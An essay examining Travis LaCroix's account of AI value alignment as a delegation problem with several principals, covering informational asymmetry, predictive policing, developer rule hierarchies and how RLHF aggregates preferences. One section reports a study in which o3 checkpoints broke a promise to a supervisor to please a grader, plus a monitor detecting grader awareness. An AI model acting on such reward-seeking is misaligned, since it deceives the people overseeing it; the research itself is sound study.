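# Travis LaCroix on whose values AI systems should be aligned with

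## Delegation to an AI system, with one principal or several

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, writes about the value alignment problem for artificial intelligence (AI), usually described as the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. He argues that this description leaves open whose values count. He instead treats alignment as a problem of delegation, in which people hand tasks to a machine, which may serve one of them well and another badly.

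### The principal-agent problem

Delegation between people often goes wrong, and economists have a model for it in which one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, an unpublished draft, uses the example of a company whose shareholders are the principals and whose chief executive is their agent. The shareholders want the share price to rise, but the chief executive may prefer to spend the profits on large bonuses for senior executives instead of paying dividends. Besides this conflict of goals, the shareholders cannot see what goes on in the company from day to day, which makes the bonuses much easier to get away with.

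Economists call this kind of gap an informational asymmetry, meaning that one party to the delegation knows something relevant that the other does not. LaCroix takes three forms of it from the economics literature. Hidden knowledge (or adverse selection) exists before the two parties have any dealings, as when a job applicant knows how skilled she is but the hiring committee does not. Hidden action (or moral hazard) arises within the relationship, as when an insured person takes risks that the insurer cannot observe but will have to pay for. The chief executive's bonuses are another example of hidden action. Under non-verifiability, principal and agent may both know what happened, but neither can prove it to an outsider such as a court, so the agent can misdescribe the facts and the principal has no remedy. The standard solutions to hidden knowledge and hidden action assume that a court can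 check the facts afterwards.

In the economic model, conflicting goals are a problem mainly when the agent has information that the principal lacks. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, relies on a result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort: if the agent has no private information, the principal can offer "a contract which perfectly controls the agent", even when their goals conflict. Suppose that a reorganisation would bring the shareholders £10 million and would cost the chief executive the equivalent of £1 million in effort and lost perks. If the shareholders can see whether she carries it out, they can promise her slightly more than £1 million for doing it and nothing otherwise. She will then do it, even though she would not have done it without the payment. If they cannot see her work, they have to tie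 her pay to something they can see, such as the share price, which also depends on luck. She may then be rewarded in a good year without making any effort, or lose out in a bad year after doing everything right.

The converse case is a guessing game. The principal picks a number, and both players receive a payoff if the agent guesses it. With ten numbers to choose from, a blind guess fails nine times in ten, even though the players' goals don't conflict.

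So conflicting goals are not sufficient for a principal-agent problem, since a contract can deal with them when nothing is hidden. They are not necessary either, since the guesser fails even though no goals conflict. LaCroix grants that the contract result is a theorem about an idealised model, which real dealings may not fit. He also holds that informational asymmetries are necessary and sufficient for such problems. The claim of sufficiency looks too strong, because when a doctor shares her patient's goals and merely knows more than he does, her knowledge is usually his reason for delegating to her.

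### The structural definition and its three axes

When the agent is a machine, delegation also involves an objective function, the mathematical quantity that training pushes the system to maximise or minimise. This function is a measurable proxy for what people really want. LaCroix and Prince (2023), in the textbook chapter *Deep Learning and Ethics*, give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces. It may capture many pieces but draw many games, when the goal was to win.

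LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, puts the pieces together in what he calls the structural definition. A value alignment problem is one that grows out of interactions in which a human principal delegates tasks to an AI agent. Such a problem can arise whenever at least one of these conditions holds:

(a) the system's objective function departs from what the principal, or principals, really want;

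(b) the principal and the system have unequal information.

In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, Nyrup (2026) points out that this identifies a broad class of problems by the circumstances that produce them. It does not define alignment itself.

LaCroix uses the definition to derive three "axes" along which a system can be misaligned. The objectives axis concerns bad proxies, and his main example is predictive policing. The declared aim of such systems is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train them on past arrests. Arrests measure where the police have been at least as much as where crime has happened. The system rates districts that were heavily policed before as high-risk, so police patrol them more and make more arrests there, which leads the system to rate them as high-risk again.

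The information axis concerns what people cannot see, check or predict about a system. LaCroix matches each of the economists' asymmetries to a problem with AI. Non-verifiability corresponds to the difficulty of checking the work of ever larger and more widespread systems, a problem AI researchers call scalable oversight. Hidden action corresponds to internal processing that nobody can fully observe, so a system may do well in training and then behave unpredictably on new kinds of data. Hidden knowledge corresponds to the black box. A developer who takes on a network with billions of parameters is like a firm that hires an employee whose abilities it cannot judge.

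The principals axis concerns the fact that a system usually has several principals, who want different things. LaCroix counts as principals the people who build, run and use a system, as well as those it only affects.

LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that improvement on one does not guarantee improvement on the others. A system with a perfect objective may still produce outputs that no one can check, and a transparent system that performs superbly may pursue one group's goals to the detriment of another. In practice, though, the axes interact. For instance, adding principals makes the objective function harder to write.

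It is not obvious how LaCroix gets from two conditions to three axes, since neither condition mentions disagreement among people. The principals axis enters because both conditions are relative to a principal. An objective function departs from what a particular person or group wants, and information is missing to a particular person or group. There is only one set of wants and information to consider when a system has one principal, but when it has several, such as a police department, a city council and the residents of a heavily policed district, it can be aligned for one and misaligned for another. The principals axis therefore specifies for whom a proxy is bad or information is missing, and is not quite a further cause of trouble on a par with those two.

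LaCroix did not at first treat the number of principals as a separate source of trouble. His 2022 draft has only two sources, conflicting objectives and unequal information. He mentions, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the sponsor of an AI project could be one individual or the whole of humanity, but his argument does not depend on which. LaCroix and Prince kept the same two conditions a year later, classing bias as a problem of objectives and explainability as a problem of information. They treated misuse as a separate subject, meaning harmful use of a system that works as designed, such as an authoritarian state using face recognition against protesters. They did say that the values in a system should represent everyone and not only dominant cultures, but this was in a summary of the philosopher Iason Gabriel's work, before they introduced the structural view.

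In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2025) added the missing axis, principals. The part of the book titled "Axes of Value Alignment" has a chapter each on objectives, information and principals. Nyrup reports that privacy, sustainability and accountability now fall under the principals axis, and so within the alignment problem.

LaCroix's view of what causes misalignment also changed. In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, he argued that alignment is a kind of principal-agent problem, that such problems are fundamentally about information, and that alignment is therefore "(primarily) a problem of informational asymmetries". He inferred that robust alignment requires linguistic communication between people and machines, because language is the most flexible way to pass on information. By 2026 he held that AI differs from the economic case on this point,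 and that a misspecified objective can cause misalignment even without an informational asymmetry. A human agent already has goals, which a contract can steer, whereas a machine has only the objective function that people give it, and nobody can write one completely and correctly.

The later view is better, and his own example of policing helps to show why. Suppose that the police, the vendor and the public all know that arrest records reflect past policing. The system still sends patrols to the wrong streets, because arrests are the data that exist. The change also bears on whose values a system serves. More communication would in principle cure misalignment if the only problem were missing information, but people who want different things from a system can understand one another completely and still disagree about which proxy it should optimise.

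### Accounts with one human overseer

Much of the technical work on alignment starts from a simpler case, with one human and one machine. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition considers only motive, so an assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them counts as aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Under LaCroix's definition, this is an informational alignment problem. Christiano deliberately kept the term narrow to separate building a system that tries to help from working out what it would be good to do.

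This account does not define precisely who the operator is. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Christiano starts with an AI that is "trying to do what you want it to do" and within a few sentences speaks of what "we" want and of a machine at cross purposes with humanity. This shift doesn't matter for the danger he has in mind, a machine that fills the future with paperclips, because you, we and humanity all object to that. But it matters for a hospital's scheduling system when doctors, managers and patients want different things.

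The assistance game gives the single human a mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between "a human or principal" and a robot. (Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who has done most to promote the idea, was one of the four authors.) At the start, chance draws a state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes what the human values. The human sees θ. The robot does not, and knows only how probable each value of θ was beforehand. At every step both players observe the current state *s*, the human takes an action *h*, the robot takes an action *m*, and both receive the same reward:

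*r* = *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ)

The robot and the human share the reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

In an example from the paper, a human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as she would on her own, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with every θ equally likely, and that assumes she is choosing as she would alone, now estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell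 and colleagues prove more generally that the behaviour that is best for a human acting alone is not always best when a robot is learning from it.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a way to solve such games with much less computation and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. They describe their goal as AI systems that act on "their human user's objectives", so the parameter θ is the user's.

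LaCroix places assistance games on the information axis, which fits how they work, since the game is built around what the robot does not know about one person. If two people shared the office, one with a θ of 0.9 and the other with a θ of 0.1, someone would have to decide whose θ the robot should learn before the game could begin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of humans with competing objectives as a possible extension. They also hold that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the information asymmetry, because people who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That seems right for one person with a definite θ. It is wrong when the correct reward function for the user is the wrong one for her neighbours, because learning more about the user cannot resolve that conflict.

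### Two doubts about the comparison with human agents

Nyrup, a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, accepts that people often delegate to AI systems they do not understand and that this causes trouble, but he doubts that the resemblance to the economists' problem extends further. In the ordinary case, the agent knows more about its own conduct and abilities than the principal does. Nyrup objects that an AI system need not have any information about its own behaviour, and may be unable to use such information as a person would. He argues that relying on the comparison risks needless anthropomorphism.

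The objection matters in practice because some of the economists' best remedies need an agent who knows the hidden information. An insurer can offer a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with a small excess, and careful drivers reveal themselves by choosing the cheap one. A menu like this can't reveal that an image classifier fails on dark photographs, because the classifier may have no internal record of the failure. Strictly speaking, there is no information asymmetry if neither side knows the fact in question.

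The structural definition probably still holds despite this. In the guessing game and the assistance game, the principal knows more than the agent, so condition (b) never required the agent to have private information. Often, too, someone else has the missing knowledge, as when the developer knows where the training data came from and the user does not. It is harder to defend the claim in LaCroix's 2022 draft that the two problems are identical in formal structure and not merely analogous. By 2026 he writes of an analogue. Nyrup would go further and reserve the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis, treating it as one part of a wider family of delegation problems.

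The other doubt concerns LaCroix's claim that an artificial agent has no inherent values, and that its apparent values are the objective function people programmed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can leave a model with an aim that nobody specified. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of OpenAI's model o3. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

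To tell these apart, the researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding job in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. Late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

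Trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little. A user or a company's leadership can be a principal, but the grader is only a proxy that developers built, so a model that sides with it against both of them serves no principal.

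These results all come from a single training run, using checkpoints without safety training and mostly short tasks. Training on made-up documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. But a gap that widens from 16 percentage points to 78 is hard to attribute to noise.

LaCroix could reply that he speaks of *inherent* values, and that the machine did not bring with it an aim that training produced. He also already assigns to the information axis the problem researchers call inner alignment, where a system's behaviour departs from the intended goal even though its objective is well specified. The o3 result fits there fairly well. Developers who see only good behaviour cannot tell which sort of model they have, and the made-up documents are a way of finding out. The case is also closer to the economists' hidden knowledge than Nyrup's objection would suggest.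 Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a monitor of the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 picked up signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

But the information axis explains only how developers might unknowingly come to rely on such a model, not why the model has that aim. Even if the developers knew everything about the late checkpoint, it would keep breaking promises whenever it expected the grader to approve, until they retrained it. In this respect it is more like the chief executive, who has goals of her own that someone has to steer, than LaCroix's contrast between human and artificial agents allows. He could move the aim to the objectives axis, but then "objective" would have to cover what a system has come to pursue as well as the function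 its builders wrote.

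## Which people count as principals

LaCroix sorts the principals of an AI system into two overlapping groups, which he calls shareholders and stakeholders. Shareholders, who need not own stock, are those directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including companies, developers, regulators, compliance officers, end users and consumers. Stakeholders are the people affected, even indirectly, by a system's creation or use, whether or not they use it themselves. A police officer who consults a crime-prediction program is a shareholder, and if she lives in a district that the program rates, she is also a stakeholder.

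The shareholders include people with very different amounts of power. A teenager chatting with a language model is a shareholder, and so is the company that trained it. This causes a problem later in the paper, where LaCroix argues that shareholders have privileged access to design choices and data, while stakeholders can neither inspect a system nor challenge its decisions. The only shareholders he names at that point are developers, firms and regulators. Ordinary users can't inspect the model either, so in this respect they are closer to stakeholders. The argument depends on who can change a system, and the division into shareholders and stakeholders matches that only roughly.

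LaCroix separates the groups because he expects the most consequential misalignment to occur where stakeholders are not also shareholders, such as when an algorithm raises a company's profits at the public's expense.

### Alignment relative to a principal

LaCroix holds that alignment is always relative to a particular principal or set of principals, and always a matter of degree. If a system has several principals, "the system is aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ones. LaCroix infers that talk of "solving" the alignment problem rests on a category mistake, and that the idea of complete alignment for everyone is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems.

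"Incoherent" seems too strong. A system is aligned for everyone if it is aligned for each person. That condition is clear enough, though no system can meet it when people want incompatible things from it. LaCroix allows that narrow systems can come close. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its target is easy to formalise, and few people have a direct stake in it. Even biologists who disagree about other things want it to predict the right shapes.

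He also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment where the objective is complex. Measuring the gap between a system's objective function and what people really want would, he says, require a formal statement of what they want, and anyone who had that could have used it to build a better system. This doesn't quite follow, because a measure can expose a bad proxy without being usable as a replacement. A survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime can show that arrest records give a distorted picture of a city, even if it is too coarse and slow to tell the police where to patrol each night.

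### Predictive policing

An invented example shows how strong the feedback loop in predictive policing can be when a program learns from arrests. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and each patrol makes five arrests a month wherever it goes. For historical reasons North has six patrols and South has four, so the records show 30 arrests a month in North and 20 in South. If the program divides patrols in proportion to arrests, the split stays at six to four, and the data never show that the districts have equal crime. If it instead moves one patrol each month to the district with more arrests, North has all ten patrols after four months. The records then show 50 arrests a month in North and no crime in South.

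Whether this program is aligned depends on whose goals we judge it by. It fails to meet the police's declared goal of reducing crime, since half the crime now happens where there are no patrols. But it may still suit a department that mainly wants a patrol schedule it can defend with figures.

LaCroix gives no separate verdict for the vendor, but his framework implies one. The vendor wants to sell the program and renew the contract. Every month the program predicts more arrests in North and the police make more arrests there, so the predictions look accurate. For the vendor, the program is well aligned, at least until a customer checks the predictions against something other than arrests.

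Residents of North are arrested more often than residents of South for the same amount of crime, while burglary victims in South wait for patrols that don't come. LaCroix adds that the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model's behaviour, so missing information harms them too. He cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls predictive policing a "crime production algorithm". But the residents don't all want the same thing. For example, a shopkeeper in North may welcome the extra patrols while her son resents them.

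### Whose values dominate

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, raise the question of whose values AI serves by contrasting ethics with values. A benchmark for ethical behaviour needs correct answers to compare a model's outputs with, so it presupposes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative". A company can call its model ethical without saying by what standard, but if it calls the model aligned with certain values, people will ask whose values they are.

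That is a good reason to prefer the word "values", but it settles less than LaCroix and Luccioni suggest. Someone who believes in moral facts can agree that every value is somebody's and still think that some people's values deserve more weight. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that even if utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, we would still have to ask "utility for whom?" But classical utilitarianism already answers that question by counting everyone's utility equally.

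Relativity alone cannot support LaCroix's political conclusions either. In his 2026 paper, he says that alignment requires shifting power towards people whom developers, corporations and regulators now leave out of decisions. But the policing program is doing well relative to the vendor. Giving the residents' complaint more weight than the vendor's satisfaction requires a moral premise that the structural definition does not contain.

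LaCroix and Luccioni cite a 2021 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of the values in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers as evidence that some principals already dominate. By their account, performance was the most common value, found in 87% of the papers, and authors with ties to corporations wrote 79% of them. LaCroix and Luccioni connect the two findings through cost. Better performance has usually meant larger models, which need more data and computing power. In the early 2010s a researcher could train a deep network on one server with a single graphics processor, but now it can take hundreds or thousands of processors. Prizing performance therefore favours whoever can pay for it, and large companies can pay much more than universities.

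The study predates ChatGPT and covers research papers, not products. An author's ties to a company don't prove that the company's interests shaped the paper. Those interests can also overlap with other people's, since hospital patients want accurate models as much as companies do. The figures are better evidence of who sets the research agenda than of whom the finished systems serve.

### How developers rank their principals

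The companies that train language models now publish documents on whose instructions a model should follow, and these address the question more directly. LaCroix does not discuss them, so the comparison with his two groups is this report's own.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. In its announcement of the document, Anthropic lists the principals as itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. According to *Understanding Principals*, a chapter in an unofficial online copy, Anthropic has the highest authority of the three, and government regulation affects Claude by influencing Anthropic's decisions. Third parties are not principals, but Claude should give weight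 to their interests. Those interests can matter a lot, because avoiding harmful actions generally takes priority over helping operators and users when the two conflict.

OpenAI has a similar ranking, which it calls the chain of command. *Sharing the Latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, put OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. OpenAI revised the rules in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged".

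Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version covers people outside the chain under the value of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. But the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which can protect these people, has moved down from the top level, and a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he relays an assessment generated by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no difference in practice.

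OpenAI gave a reason for not treating humanity as a principal in *Our Approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It said that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument has some merit, although a company that writes the highest-ranking rules is already adjudicating morality to some extent.

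In LaCroix's terms, both companies take their principals from among the shareholders. Other people receive consideration but have no authority to give instructions. A model could therefore be poorly aligned for someone who never uses it, even if it followed either document perfectly. The documents also distinguish obeying a person from considering her interests. LaCroix uses "principal" to cover both, which leaves him open to an objection.

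### People who delegate nothing

Nyrup accepts that some cases fit the principals axis. On an online platform, for example, users and owners all delegate tasks to the same system, which serves them very unequally on privacy. But he rejects extending the axis to people who never interact with the system, such as those who suffer from the environmental damage it causes. He asks readers to imagine a child who dies in a mine that supplies rare earth minerals for microchips, and who never used any of the technology made from them.

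Her death is a grave injustice, but the structural definition concerns problems that arise when someone delegates a task to an AI system, and she delegated nothing. Nyrup suggests that her complete exclusion from such delegation is a core part of the injustice. If LaCroix calls her a principal whose goals the system fails to serve, he describes her as a badly served client, when nobody treated her as a client. Cases like hers are part of why Nyrup would keep the name "value alignment" for the objectives axis.

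The timing of the child's death makes the difficulty worse. A better objective function or a right to inspect the program's data could help the residents of North, but neither would have saved the child, who may have died before the chip was made, let alone the system that runs on it. The structural definition locates misalignment in a system's objective or in what people know about the system, and her death had nothing to do with either.

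Nyrup published his review on 10 June 2026. LaCroix's latest paper, written for a conference about two weeks later, does not discuss the review, so any reply has to be drawn from what he says there for other reasons. He writes that a principal may be "an individual affected by an AI system", and he counts people affected by a system's creation as well as by its use. This makes the child a principal by stipulation, which is what Nyrup objects to.

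LaCroix could give a better reply. He says that failures on the principals axis are conflicts over authority, representation and decision-making power, not merely disagreements about values. On that reading, the child should have been a principal but wasn't, and her exclusion is itself the failure. This is close to how Nyrup describes the injustice. LaCroix also wants people to ask, of any proposed system, whose interests determine "whether it should exist at all", and that question does cover the mine.

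A drawback of the reply is that it makes "principal" a partly moral term. In the economists' sense, one can identify the principal by looking at who appointed whom. If principals are instead the people who ought to have a say, one must decide who deserves a say before applying the definition, and LaCroix offers no test for this.

The residents of North are easier to defend as principals. LaCroix mentions citizens and their elected representatives as an ordinary case of delegation. The residents elect a city council, which funds the police, who use the program, so a chain of delegation starts with the residents even though none of them chose the program. No such chain connects the child to the chip maker. LaCroix could require one and keep his main example, but then neither the child nor the residents who cannot vote would count as principals.

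### Conflicting principals as a separate problem

Even among people who do delegate, disagreement is not quite a further cause of misalignment, since the neglected group's complaint is already about a bad proxy or missing information. But such cases justify separate treatment because they need a different remedy. Developers can always look for a better proxy for a single principal, but if two principals want different things, no objective function can match both. Even a perfect proxy for one leaves the other with a complaint, and somebody has to decide whose complaint to accept.

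### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, offer a way to account for the child without asking whether she delegated anything. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

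In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants, so social alignment has failed instead, even though the program and the damage are the same.

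The difference between the two kinds of alignment lies in externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. That term fits the child in the mine better than "principal" does. The fit is still imperfect, because Korinek and Balwit are concerned with the effects of AI systems and the goals they pursue, and her death didn't result from any goal of the finished system. They also don't ask for all externalities to be eliminated. They think a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having if society would choose that balance. Few people would accept the same reasoning about a child's death, and Korinek and Balwit do allow for rights as a way to express what a society agrees on.

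They also address the question of whose values count. In social alignment, the principal is society, which they say can mean anything from a small group to all of humanity. An AI system that serves the workers, owners and suppliers of one corporation is socially aligned at the level of that corporation, even if it harms a rival firm. Whether a system counts as aligned therefore depends on the group being considered, much as it depends on the principal in LaCroix's account.

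The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the policing program. Korinek and Balwit admit that societies do not have a settled preference on every question, so they count a system as socially aligned if it does not contradict preferences that people generally share. If the residents of North object to the patrols and the rest of the city wants them, there may be no general agreement for the program to contradict. If North is small enough, the city may count as nearly unanimous despite the residents' objections. Korinek and Balwit could answer that people generally oppose active discrimination against minorities, but that helps North only if the rest of the city sees the patrols as discrimination. On LaCroix's account, the program is misaligned for the residents of North whatever the rest of the city thinks.

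## Combining values that conflict

LaCroix thinks that when a system's principals want different things, aligning it with the values they all share fails if the principals are humanity as a whole. Each extra person can shrink the set of shared values but never enlarge it. If each person independently has a 90% chance of holding some specific value, the chance that fifty people all hold it is about 0.5%. LaCroix concludes that the set of specific preferences common to humanity is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. Everyone may share values such as justice and welfare, but these are too abstract to serve as a machine's objective. Two people can both value justice and still disagree about whether the police should send more patrols to North.

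Iason Gabriel was more hopeful in 2020. He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. For example, a Catholic and an atheist can agree that the state should not punish anyone for their religion. This principle is much more specific than "justice", and a developer could test whether a system violates it. So people with different moral beliefs can share some principles that are specific enough to use, though these may cover only a small part of what a general-purpose system has to decide.

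An invented example helps test LaCroix's argument. A hundred people have to choose one of three policies, and each rates every policy from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of sixty people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rating from each of the other forty | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Borda points | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Mean rating | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Whether these hundred people have any shared values depends on what counts as sharing. No policy is everyone's first choice, so they share nothing if sharing a value means having the same favourite. But all of them find B acceptable, since the sixty rate A and B above 0.8 and the forty rate B and C above 0.8. LaCroix could reply that one more person who rates B at 0 would leave them with no shared values on this reading too, and that such a person is bound to exist among eight billion. He would be right, but groups can make decisions without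 unanimity if they have a rule for combining their views.

Different rules give different results here. Majority vote picks A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The Borda count, which gives two points to each person's first choice, one to their second and none to their last, also picks A. The mean rating picks B. A mean makes sense only if ratings are comparable between people, so that one person's 0.9 means as much as another's. Majority vote and the Borda count avoid that assumption by using only the order of people's preferences. Because they ignore the size of the differences, A wins even though each of the sixty rates it only 0.1 above B and each of the forty rates it 0.9 below B.

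### What RLHF aggregates

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also apply a rule of this kind, usually without having chosen it. They show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The standard reward model assumes that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

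*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

where *u* is the score. Each response has a single score, whoever is judging, as if all the answers came from one slightly erratic person.

LaCroix objects that RLHF mainly fits models to people's average preferences. He thinks this smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and groups, though RLHF's defenders often call it democratic.

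Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard RLHF ranks responses by their Borda count, which in this setting is the share of comparisons that a response wins. This is not quite the same as using the average. In the policy example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so training would push a system towards A, which would leave the forty worse off than averaging would.

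Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

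The mean would not always be a better guide, because it gives full weight to strong preferences, including those of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the mean from comparisons alone. The two rankings do agree under some conditions, for instance if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same bell curve for every response, but that condition fails when people split into two opposed camps.

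The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the forty pretended that B was their favourite, B would win with 140 points to A's 120, and they would get a policy they rate at 0.9 instead of one they rate at 0. The consensus policy wins in this example only if people lie, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates.

All this assumes that people always pick the option they rate higher. Suppose instead that they sometimes pick the lower-rated option when the ratings are close, and that the sixty pick B over A a quarter of the time and the forty pick B over C a quarter of the time. B now wins 62.5% of its comparisons, A 52.5% and C 35%, so RLHF favours B. The inconsistency helps because how often people make these choices shows how strongly they feel.

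Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how well a method can do with this information. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A parameter β represents how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 10, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 10, every method therefore delivers only about a fifth of the best achievable average utility for some populations.

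Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, reaches this limit. RLHF can do far worse when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does, because RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. But a consistent majority can still decide the outcome under Nash learning. If the sixty always choose A, A beats every rival and Nash learning picks it too.

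Real reward models are also messier than the Borda result suggests. They learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise to responses that nobody has compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this obscures the rule they apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2024 result about reward models that score a response by adding up weighted features. Such a model can rank *b* above *a* even when everyone prefers *a*, if the two differ so little that other comparisons determine the weights.

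Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the chance of at least one such cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a more favourable reading. If the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, an RLHF model has the same overall impact as a system that picks a labeller at random for each question and answers as that person would. Over many questions, a minority would then have influence in proportion to the labels its members supplied. This tempers LaCroix's charge of erasure, but it does little for a student who asks just once about paying for college, or for a group that supplied no labels.

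Developers need not accept the Borda count. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training objectives that correspond to other classical voting rules, so a developer can choose a rule deliberately. Somebody still has to choose, and voting theory has no rule that is best in every respect.

### Voting on moral dilemmas

Some researchers have proposed settling ethical choices by an explicit vote. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, which LaCroix discusses at length in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Players chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, such as hitting a group of pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the driver. Other scenarios set the young against the elderly, or people of high social status against those of low status. The game collected nearly 40 million answers. Players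 around the world tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million players to model each player's preferences. Each model predicts that player's choices in new scenarios, and the researchers merged the individual models into one. When a car faces a dilemma, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the merged model predicts. The vote is a last resort for cases where technical means cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not dictate an answer.

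They also proved that under their model the common voting rules all accept the same winner, so it hardly matters which one the car uses. This result depends heavily on the model. If the forty people in the policy example sincerely preferred B to C, a count of first choices would pick A and the Borda count would pick B. The merged model cannot represent camps like these because it treats society as one set of scores plus random noise of the same size for every option.

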